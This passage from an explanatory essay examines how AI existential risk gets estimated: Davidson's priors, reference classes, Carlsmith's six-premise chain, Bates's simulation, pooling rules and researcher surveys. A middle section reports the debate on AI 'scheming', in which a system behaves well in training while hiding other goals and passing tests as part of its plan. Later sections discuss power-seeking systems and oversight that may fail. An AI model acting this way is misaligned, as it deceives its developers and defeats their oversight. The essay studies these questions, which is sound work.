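|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 4% to 12% | Most |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 9% | Weakly |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 8% | Somewhat |
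| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 6% | Least |

The top row draws on eleven scientific and technological achievements that took a median of 75 years. Because the list contains only successes, Davidson lowered the conservative estimate. The upper limit in the second row is meant to rule out implausibly high probabilities. If researchers in ten fields were each pursuing a transformative technology, it would probably be too generous to expect several of them to succeed within a decade. The third row is based on the assumption that two developments in all of history have been transformative enough to count. Davidson has good data only on how long mathematicians took to settle conjectures, but considers proving a theorem the least similar of these comparisons to building AGI.

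Davidson put f between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with a best guess of 1/300, and wrote that a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. Davidson described all four arguments as "fairly weak".

The user must also decide when to start counting. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, there are about seven thousand years of failure, and at f = 1/100 the chance of AGI by 2036 drops from 9% to 0.2%. Davidson objects that a year in the ancient world brought far less technical progress than a year does now. Weighting each year by its economic growth raises the figure to 4%.

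The estimate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Davidson tried measuring attempts by growth in total researcher-years, and by growth in the computing power used to develop AI systems, instead of by calendar years. Both were increasing fast, so the years to 2036 would contain many more attempts. The central estimate rose from 4% with calendar years to 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power. A weighted mixture of these versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, gave 8%, and other choices that Davidson found plausible gave 1% to 18%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the scheme in diagrams.

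### What the reviewers said

Davidson published three academic reviews of the report, with replies. In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), which discusses a draft, the economist Robin Hanson first complained about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions, so that readers have to dig for them. Hanson's larger worry was that Davidson's basic model makes AGI more likely to arrive in 1957 than in any later year, whereas the true distribution may peak somewhere in the middle. Such a mismatch most distorts estimates of an early arrival, such as the 8% chance by 2036. Hanson would trust the model more for a median date.

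Davidson had tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These models gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades they agreed with the simple model to within a factor of two, because nobody knows how many steps remain. This is a fair answer to Hanson's objection if a forecaster has no idea how far along the research is, but the objection has more force if the forecaster has some idea.

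The computer scientist Joseph Halpern thought the report was the most serious attempt at the question so far, but he would not have bet money on its conclusions. He pointed out that a government might turn against AI research, or one country might attack another to stop it from getting AGI first. Either event would change the annual chance of success, which the basic model treats as fixed. He also objected to expressing so much uncertainty as a single probability, because this hides how little confidence there is in the estimate.

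The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser made a similar complaint about the draft's figure of 7.3%, which seemed too precise for such vague inputs. They suggested a wider range, or perhaps no precise probability at all. The logician George Boole expressed the same doubt in 1854, when he wrote that it would be "unphilosophical" to claim that the strength of an expectation can be given a number (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

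None of the three reviews included an alternative estimate, and Halpern said that if one wanted a single number, Davidson's was probably as reasonable as any other.

Davidson's dates are now outdated. The report was published in March 2021, before ChatGPT, and deliberately left out all evidence about how capable AI systems were or how fast they were improving. At f = 1/300, the five years from 2021 to 2025 lower the next year's chance only from 1/364 to 1/369. In the model, they are just five more failures to develop AGI, even though AI improved enormously in that time. Davidson meant the result as a starting point for people to update on other evidence, and there is now a great deal of evidence about AGI.

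The same formula gives very different probabilities of human extinction depending on when the counting starts. Our species has survived for about 300,000 years. If each year counts as a chance for it to die out, Laplace's f of 1/2 gives a probability of extinction in the next hundred years of 100/300,101, or about 0.03%. But someone could argue that the relevant period began in 1945, when people first built a weapon that might one day destroy civilization. Counting only the 80 years from 1946 to 2025 gives 100/181, or about 55%.

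### Counting possible goals

Laplace's assumption that every value of p is equally likely applies the principle of indifference, under which someone with no reason to favor any possibility over another should give them all the same probability. The principle has the same problem with Davidson's months and years as it had with the factory that makes cubes of unknown size. A person who treats every monthly chance of success as equally likely is not treating every yearly chance as equally likely.

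*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) adds an example from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and someone draws a straight line across the circle at random. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the line is chosen, and "at random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies that. Choosing the line's two endpoints at random on the edge gives a probability of 1/3. Choosing a random point on a radius and drawing the line through it at a right angle to the radius gives 1/2. Choosing the line's midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4.

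People often apply the principle without noticing, believing they are being humble. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal imagines asking a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The friend thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. Most events one could describe never happen, so knowing little about an event is not a reason to give it a middling probability.

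An influential argument for AI risk seems to rest on indifference. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, has examined the danger of "scheming", in which an AI system behaves well during training only because it is waiting for a chance to pursue some other goal. An honest system needs fairly specific goals, the ones its trainers are rewarding, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well for now would serve nearly all of them. The argument is that there are therefore "more" possible schemers than honest systems, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version, that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer and the possibility therefore deserves real weight.

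Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody. A neural network that has learned a task properly has to compute something specific, while a network that has only memorized its training examples can give any answer on new ones. By this reasoning, there are "more" memorizers, so training should nearly always produce one. They work this out for a network trained on 992 problems in adding four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to answer all the problems has over 430 million digits. Requiring correct answers to the 992 training problems removes only about 4,300 of those digits, and almost none of the remaining possibilities amount to addition. Yet networks trained in this way do learn to solve problems they have never seen.

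A network can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still do no better than chance on anything else. Tom Goldstein and colleagues built such networks by rewarding them for doing badly on new data. Ordinary training on the same task passed close to these networks but reached one that was right 98.5% of the time on new data, so training doesn't pick at random from all the networks that fit the training examples.

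The parody works only if goals are like behaviors. The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed that indifference applies only to whatever is most fundamental, so if X explains Y, we may spread our probability evenly over X but not over Y. If an AI system stored its goal in a separate compartment, and that goal explained everything the system did, one could count goals without having to count behaviors. Belrose and Pope deny that training produces such a compartment. They think a network learns a collection of habits, and that a "goal" is our summary of them.

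They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, but their main argument doesn't support that number. It shows that counting possibilities can't justify a high probability, which leaves the probability unknown. They briefly offer some of the separate evidence that a low probability needs, such as a tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must change its behavior sharply in response to a subtle cue. This is the right kind of evidence, but it only weakly supports a probability as low as 0.1%.

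### The replies

Hubinger and others defended a corrected version of the argument. A network's behavior depends on a huge number of internal settings, and many more combinations of settings produce a simple function than a complicated one. If we count combinations of settings instead of functions, we should expect networks to learn addition, as they do, so the parody doesn't apply to the corrected argument. The corrected argument leads to a pessimistic conclusion only if the goals we want are complicated compared with the alternatives, which Hubinger's side believes they are.

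A skeptic in the same discussion asked what counting the possibilities adds once simplicity decides their weights. If a bent coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be very confident that its bias is close to 60%, even though almost every possible guess about the bias is wrong. Defenders answered that adding up weighted possibilities is how anyone calculates a probability. They are right, but they concede most of Belrose and Pope's point, because the conclusion now depends on the weights, which depend on how training works.

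Another reply is that memorizing is easier to detect than scheming. Engineers can catch a network that has only memorized its training examples by testing it on new ones, but a capable schemer would pass this test because giving the right answers is part of its plan. Success at generalizing is therefore weaker evidence against scheming than the parody suggests, at least for systems capable of such planning.

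Experiments on simpler systems provide evidence for both sides. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, which is the failure pessimists expect. But when the researchers moved the coin in just a couple of percent of the training games, the program learned to go after the coin. It learned none of the countless stranger rules that would also have fitted those games.

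In 2026, a commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* argued that Bertrand's paradox doesn't help the optimist, because friendly minds make up a tiny fraction of possible minds under almost any description that doesn't have friendliness built into it. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. The author suggested that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal smarter than a mouse would give it legs, yet legs are common because evolution favors them. But nobody knows how hard it is to set up a training process that favors leaving people alive.

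The same commenter offered some admittedly invented numbers. A network with random settings might have a 1 in 10^9999 chance of being friendly. Learning from human writing might raise this to about 20%, and further training to about 50%. If so, the final figure depends almost entirely on judgments about training, and hardly at all on the count of possible minds.

Other critics have been harsher. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the reasoning to that of creationists, who calculate that hardly any sequences of amino acids make a working protein and conclude that life must have had a designer. The alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout worried in a memo that activists and researchers in Washington were basing policy proposals on unsound arguments, particularly the counting argument. Even most defenders now agree that a simple count proves little. The 2026 post still gives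 counting arguments some weight, but less the further they are from how developers train AI systems.

### Choosing a comparison

Past cases seem to be a better basis for a probability than a list of possibilities, but some popular comparisons include very few cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, rely on an analogy with natural selection, which shaped humans to have offspring, yet humans invented contraception. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that they use this analogy in place of evidence. The analogy gives a reference class of one case. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of a bad outcome is 1/2 with no cases at all, and one bad case raises it only to 2/3. The analogy is more useful as an illustration of how a process can shape a mind without giving it the intended goal.

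Species extinctions are more plentiful. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which at a constant rate means about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying out in a given century. Humans are much more numerous, widespread and adaptable than a typical mammal, so their risk from ordinary causes should be lower, but they also create dangers that no other mammal has faced. Most species in the fossil record died out from causes such as changes in climate, so their average lifespan is no guide to how people would fare against a machine they had built.

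Another approach is to extrapolate from smaller accidents and attacks to a disaster that kills everybody. titotal tried this with data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Attacks become rarer by a constant factor each time the death toll multiplies by ten. Extending this pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism over the next 50 years.

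He advises readers not to take this figure very seriously. The data cover about three powers of ten, and the extrapolation covers seven more. A slight downward bend in the line would make the answer a thousand times smaller. The line's steepness also changed over the period. Its exponent ranged from 1.5 to 3, and over seven powers of ten that difference alone changes the result by a factor of about 30 billion. A similar calculation for deaths caused by AI would have too few deaths to work from, and would probably yield a tiny risk. It would also describe past AI systems, which are not the ones people worry about.

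Optimists like to compare AI with earlier technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity. The risk this comparison implies depends on how many technologies we count. With k harmless technologies, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1/(k + 2) chance of causing extinction. If we count a thousand inventions of every kind, the risk from AI is about 0.1%. If we count only the two transformations that Davidson assumed, it is 25%. A narrower class resembles AI more closely but contains fewer cases, so the estimate again depends heavily on the prior, which under Laplace's rule is an implausible 1/2. The comparison also fails on the point that worries pessimists most, because a steam engine can't notice that someone is about to turn it off and take steps to prevent this.

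Skeptics also cite failed predictions of doom. The preacher William Miller expected the Second Coming in 1844, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich warned in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade. Every past prediction that humanity was about to die out has been wrong, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be alive to look back on a correct one. Warnings of smaller disasters are a fairer test, and their record is mixed. Epidemiologists warned for years of a pandemic like COVID. The year-2000 computer bug did far less damage than feared, partly because programmers spent years fixing it. The record of past predictions mainly measures how far to trust people who make alarming ones. It can justify discounting Hubinger's word, but it has no bearing on whether Hubinger's arguments are sound.

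Pessimists prefer to compare AI with a more capable species meeting less capable ones. All the other human species have disappeared, and gorillas survive only where people let them. But only one or two percent of the mammal species alive in 1500 have died out since, and rats and crows do well in cities. The comparison therefore suggests a high chance of extinction if it covers only humanity's closest relatives and a low one if it covers all mammals. It supports a loss of control much better than extinction, since even thriving species have little influence over what people do. The comparison breaks down because people design and train AI systems and can test them before release, while gorillas had no such control over humans. Humans also evolved to compete for land and food, whereas an AI system would compete for them only if its goals required it.

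Economists offer another possible comparison, the long-run history of economic growth, though it is more relevant to how fast AI might transform the economy than to whether people survive.

### Does mixing the classes help?

Optimists tend to cite technologies and failed prophecies as comparisons, while pessimists tend to cite species. Each side can be accused of picking the reference class that supports what it already believed. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the choice always comes down to the analyst's intuition, even for ordinary risks.

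Tetlock's example of a Greek exit from the euro shows that a novel event can have too many reference classes as easily as too few. Each class it might belong to has its own base rate, and nothing about the Greek crisis showed which rate was correct. Greece kept the euro, but a single outcome can't settle the question. Tetlock finds such cases encouraging and thinks that even the Soviet collapse and the Arab Spring belonged to classes that forecasters could have used. A forecaster who answers hundreds of political questions can learn which comparisons tend to work, but there is no such feedback about extinction.

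The natural compromise is to use several classes at once, as Davidson did, but the result then depends on how we choose and combine them. Suppose four classes give risk estimates of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 50%. Their simple average is 12.8%, nearly all of it from the highest figure. If we cut the weight of the 50% class from 25% to 5% and divide the rest equally, the average falls to just under 3%. The geometric mean (the fourth root of the four numbers' product) is about 0.5%. Splitting the 0.1% class into two that give the same figure lowers the simple average to about 10%.

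Davidson updated the weights by Bayes' theorem, so evidence can sometimes correct them. Suppose that in 1956 we had given equal weight to first-year chances of AGI of 1/2, 1/100 and 1/300. The probability of 64 straight failures would be 1.5%, 61% and 82% respectively, and updating on those failures would change the weights to about 1%, 42% and 57%. This nearly eliminates the 1/2 chance, which is Laplace's prior, without anyone having to judge it implausible. It does little to separate 1/100 from 1/300, although 1/100 gives about twice the chance of AGI by 2036.

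The record is even less helpful for extinction. A reference class that implies a risk of 0.01% per century and one that implies 0.1% both made humanity almost certain to survive the last hundred years, so our survival raises the odds of the lower figure by less than one part in a thousand. Comparing AI to a more capable species implies a high risk only once AI systems can outmaneuver people in general, so the years before then aren't evidence against the comparison.

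Mixing answers the charge of cherry-picking if the forecaster publishes the list and the weights, because a critic can then change them and see how the result changes. But the choice is still a matter of judgment, and publishing only the final average hides that judgment in a number that looks more objective than any of its parts. Davidson set the weights by intuition, said so, and published a calculator in which readers could enter their own.

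## What goes wrong when a risk is estimated by multiplying steps?

A forecaster who finds no convincing past cases can instead multiply the probabilities of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. The best-known estimate of this kind is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. Some critics think this method overstates the risk because it ignores doubt about each step, while others think it understates the risk because multiplying many probabilities nearly always gives a small number.

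### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith asks whether AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The systems he considers outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and understand how power over people would help them carry those plans out. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

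| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
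| 5. The problem grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Because each figure is conditional on the earlier premises, multiplying them is correct even if the premises are closely related:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5)

Carlsmith gave premise 4 a 35% chance of being false, partly because people would probably see smaller failures first and respond to them. The trillion dollars of damage in premise 4 is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but still very far from the outcome in premise 5.

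Carlsmith treated his estimate of about 5% as uncertain. Low and high guesses for the premises gave results between about 1% and 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Fairly small changes to them would have been enough. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% doubles the product to just over 10%, although no figure rises by more than 12 percentage points.

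### Bates's simulation

The health economist Alex Bates argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) that people who multiply single best guesses misjudge the risk. Health economists routinely study parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers that go into a model, and Bates thought AI forecasters had neglected it. Bates entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-making organization. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if someone builds AGI, and had said that an estimate of 3% would make it change course.

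Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about a version of Carlsmith's steps. This version left out premise 1, because the contest question assumed that AGI would exist, and added a step to exclude deliberate misuse. Fourteen of the respondents considered themselves experts. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%.

Bates then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to explain why we see no aliens. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. One low answer makes the whole product low, and a high answer elsewhere can't make up for it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% leaves that unchanged.

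Just over half of the products were below 3%, so Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. About 5% of the products were 50% or higher. Bates gave 1.6% as a single best estimate.

### The mean and the median

A small case shows what the simulation does. Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. The product is then 0.81 a quarter of the time, 0.09 half of the time and 0.01 a quarter of the time. The median, or middle value, is 0.09. The mean is

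¼ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.09 + ¼ × 0.01 = 0.25

which is also the product of the average for each step, 0.5 × 0.5. Doubt about the steps has lowered the median without changing the mean. The gap grows with the length of the chain. With six such steps, the mean is 1.6% and the median is 0.07%.

In the two-step case, someone deciding whether to pay for protection needs to know that the chance of the catastrophe happening is 25%, even though the risk is probably below 10%. If full protection costs 15% of what the catastrophe would destroy, it is worth buying at a risk of 25%, but a person who went by the median of 9% would wrongly turn it down.

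The spread is useful if the person can learn more before deciding. If an investigation would reveal the true probability, they would buy protection only in the quarter of cases where the risk is 81%, at an average cost of 3.75% of what is at stake. Uncovered losses would add an average of 4.75%, for a total of 8.5%. Always buying protection would cost 15%, so the investigation is worth up to 6.5% of what is at stake.

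This supports Bates's best point, which is that funders should spend much more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low, starting with whether people could contain a misbehaving system. He compared AI to a house that seems to have a 10% risk of fire each year, until a builder mentions that houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50% risk and all other houses have a 1% risk. The owner should find out who did the wiring before buying insurance against a medium-sized risk.

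However, a survey can't show that the risk is spread out in this way. Two respondents might both say 50%, one because they think our survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040, and the other because they think AI systems will turn out to be either very easy or almost impossible to control. Only the second has much to gain from an investigation, but the simulation treats their answers as the same.

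The 1.6% figure also cannot be the overall chance of catastrophe. If about 5% of the possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone add at least about 2.5 percentage points to the overall chance. The arithmetic mean of all 5,000 products was 9.65%.

### Combining people who disagree

The figure of 1.6% came from a rule called the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 1% means odds of 1/99. To pool n estimates, we multiply their odds, take the nth root and turn the result back into a probability:

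O = [p₁/(1 − p₁) × … × pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^(1/n)

pooled probability = O / (1 + O)

For estimates of 50% and 1%, O is the square root of 1/99, or about 0.1, and the pooled probability is about 9%. The simple average is 25.5%. The geometric mean of the probabilities themselves doesn't work, because it gives 7% for catastrophe and 70% for survival, which don't add to 100%.

Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, where Bates posted the essay, had already argued about which rule to prefer. Defenders of the geometric mean of odds point out that it beat the simple average when Ville Satopää and colleagues pooled the answers of 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions, and that it did slightly better on about 850 resolved Metaculus questions. Another advantage is that it responds to well-informed people who are very confident. Suppose one person says 10% and an insider says either 1 in 1,000 or 1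 in 10,000. The simple average is about 5% in both cases, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1% in the first and 0.3% in the second.

The other side sees this sensitivity as a danger. In one participant's example, you can take a prize worth 10 for certain or gamble on one worth 500. Two experts put the chance of winning the gamble at 10% and 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 if you use the simple average of their estimates, and about 5 if you use the geometric mean of odds. If the second expert put the chance at zero, the geometric mean would also be zero, and no prize would justify the gamble, however much the first expert knew.

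*Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a person who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the ordinary rules of probability give the simple average, 5.5%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%. One proposed compromise was to use the simple average when the estimates rest on rival assumptions, only one of which can be true, and the geometric mean when all the experts have already weighed one another's arguments.

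Neither rule always works, because the right way to pool estimates depends on what each person knows and how much of it the others know too. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. Ann looks at her card and puts Carol's chance of winning at 50%, so she can't have the king. Bob looks at his and also says 50%, so he can't have it either. Carol must therefore have the king, and the correct pooled estimate is 100%.

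The simple average suits Bates's final step better. He presented the 5,000 products as worlds we might be living in, and the chance of an event across possible worlds is the simple average of its chances in each. The 42 answers to each question are opinions, which can reasonably be pooled with a geometric mean. A commenter who worked at the foundation behind the contest suggested using the geometric mean for the opinions about each step and the simple average for the final result. Bates replied that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean and cared mainly about the distribution. The choice still mattered for the contest, because only the geometric mean of 1.6%, not the simple average of 9.65%, would have drastically revised the fund's 15%.

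A few very low answers also greatly lowered the estimate. When a reader asked about outliers, Bates removed the most extreme answers to each question, and the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

### Long chains and missing routes

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the opposite complaint, that a person can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. He named this the multiple-stage fallacy. It works because people hesitate to give any stage a very high probability. If each stage gets 90%, ten stages multiply to 35% and twenty to 12%.

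People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith's premise 5 applies only if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, despite whatever governments did about earlier failures. People in that world have proved bad at controlling AI, so the chance of a further failure should be higher than it seems today. A forecaster who pictures today's world instead will give too low a figure.

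Multiplying the average probability of each step can understate the risk when the steps depend on the same uncertain fact. Suppose two steps each have a probability of 0.9 if AI systems are hard to control and 0.1 if they are not, and both cases are equally likely. Each step's average probability is 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25, but the probability that both steps happen is (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41. For six such steps, multiplying the averages gives 1.6%, while the correct figure is 27%.

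Bates admitted that his method was "incredibly brittle" when steps are correlated, because it combines different people's answers to successive questions. He later multiplied each respondent's own answers together, and the geometric mean of odds came to 2.3%. The mixing therefore made little difference to that figure, although this check would not reveal correlations that the respondents had overlooked.

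A chain also leaves out every other route to the same disaster. Carlsmith accepts that his product is a lower bound because, for example, someone might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Bates's version considers only one AGI, but people who contained the first might fail to contain a later one. If ten systems each had an independent 5% chance of causing disaster, the chance that at least one would do so is about 40%.

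Carlsmith replied that short arguments have their own bias, because they can make it hard to see how many things would have to go wrong. Some events do require many steps. As a check, he rebuilt the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't think this proved much, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

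Bates's survey is a better test because it also asked people directly for the overall risk. Their answers averaged 23.2%, against 18.7% from multiplying the steps. For the self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Splitting the question into steps seems to have lowered the estimate by about a fifth to a quarter, although respondents who saw both questions may have tried to make their answers agree. A bias of that size would be too small to explain why some people say 1% and others 50%.

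The objection is strongest against steps that aren't necessary for a catastrophe. Carlsmith wrote that he would be much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one of his premises was false. Someone who would be just as worried if premise 2 were false should leave it out of the multiplication.

### Counting ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from four "survival stories", or ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau), or humanity might ban the research (a cultural plateau). Powerful systems might have goals that keep them from destroying us (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that lack such goals (oversight). Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so p(doom) is the product of the chances of failure.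 Each chance of success in the table assumes that the stories to its left have failed.

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
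| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each chance of failure, which multiplies to a factor of 6,561 in the result. Cappelen and colleagues think the problems with each story are too serious to justify the strong optimist's confidence, and conclude that p(doom) is at least about 5%. They count a loss of autonomy as doom, as well as extinction, and look ahead a few thousand years, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's.

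Starting from survival pushes optimists to say which story they believe. It still has the problems of multiplying, but leaving out a route to survival makes its estimate too high, whereas leaving out a route to disaster makes Carlsmith's too low. A fifth survival story with a 50% chance would cut the moderate optimist's p(doom) to about 3%. Someone who assigned 50% to every step because they were unsure would get 6.25% from the four survival stories and 1.6% from Carlsmith's six premises, only because the number of steps differs.

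The stories can also fail together. An AI system in conflict with humanity over resources would be harder to align and to oversee. If the moderate optimist thought oversight had a 90% chance of failing once alignment had failed, p(doom) would rise from 6.25% to about 11%.

Survival can also depend on a long series of steps. Cappelen and colleagues argue that oversight would have to keep working for thousands of years while AI systems became more powerful, so small risks would accumulate. A constant risk of 0.1% a year would add up to 63% over a thousand years. Here, dividing the future into more stages makes survival look less likely, so a skeptic could accuse the pessimists of the multiple-stage fallacy.

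### When the model is wrong

Bates varied the numbers in Carlsmith's model but mostly kept its structure. Model uncertainty is the chance that the structure itself is wrong, or, in a forecast from a trend, that the curve has the wrong shape. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for it. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument behind the estimate is sound. A report can give only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument holds. The probability we want is

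P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a model puts a risk at one in a million, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

This is about eleven times the model's figure, and roughly 90% of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

Assuming only a 1 in 1,000 chance that an argument is flawed is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. An argument can have errors in its theory, model or arithmetic, and even simple arithmetic goes wrong surprisingly often. Hospitals get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of the cases studied, although lives depend on it. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software produced figures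 in imperial units and another treated them as metric.

Estimates made by multiplying steps are least reliable when the probability is very small. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in an Oxford talk on the fundamental laws of nature. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

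The correction also lowers very high estimates. Suppose Yampolskiy's 99.99% rests on an argument with a 1% chance of being wrong, and humanity has an even chance of survival if the argument is wrong. The chance of survival then rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200. Bates's simulation has the same problem with very low estimates, because some of its products were around one in a million. If there is a 10% chance that the six steps miss a route to disaster that carries a 5% risk, the total risk can't be below 0.5%.

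Correcting for the chance that the model is wrong could raise or lower a mid-range estimate such as Carlsmith's 5%. With a 20% chance that the model is badly wrong, the estimate falls to 4.2% if the risk in that case is 1%, and rises to 8% if that risk is 20%.

Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument gives strong protection against a flaw in the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. Estimates of AI risk have had little of this protection. When Bates searched for models that gave a probability to every step, he found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it, which put new numbers into the same structure and so shared any flaw in it.

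The formula also requires the probability of catastrophe given that the model is wrong, which the model can't supply. The forecaster has to use a prior, which is hard to choose. Someone who thinks Carlsmith's model is as likely to be badly wrong as right would estimate the risk at 3% with a prior of 1%, and at 12.5% with a prior of 20%.

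## Do surveys of AI researchers measure expert opinion?

A forecaster who can't justify their own prior might use the prior of the people who know AI best. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. By contrast, a team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers for their views in 2025, and *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) concluded that they were not concerned about that threat.

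Both results could be right, since a researcher may want to slow AI down because of job losses or misinformation. Neither headline gives a probability of catastrophe. For that, people usually cite the surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, answered critics in the group's *FAQ* in October 2025. She described the 2024 results as "coming soon", so most of the argument is about the 2023 survey.

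### Who answered in 2023

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 in six leading AI conferences and journals. They sent 20,066 emails, of which 18,459 arrived, and about 15% of the people reached (2,778) replied. The survey took about 16 minutes, and they paid respondents $50.

Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Everyone also got a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

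| Outcome | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| High-level machine intelligence turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 9.0% | 5% |

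Headlines turned this into a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, dropping the words about disempowerment. AI Impacts concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and that some respondents wrote comments about other outcomes. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the survey may have been biased toward alarm.

### The people who didn't answer

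Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey hold different opinions from the people who don't. If r is the response rate, A the average answer among responders and B the average that non-responders would have given, the average for everyone invited is

r × A + (1 − r) × B

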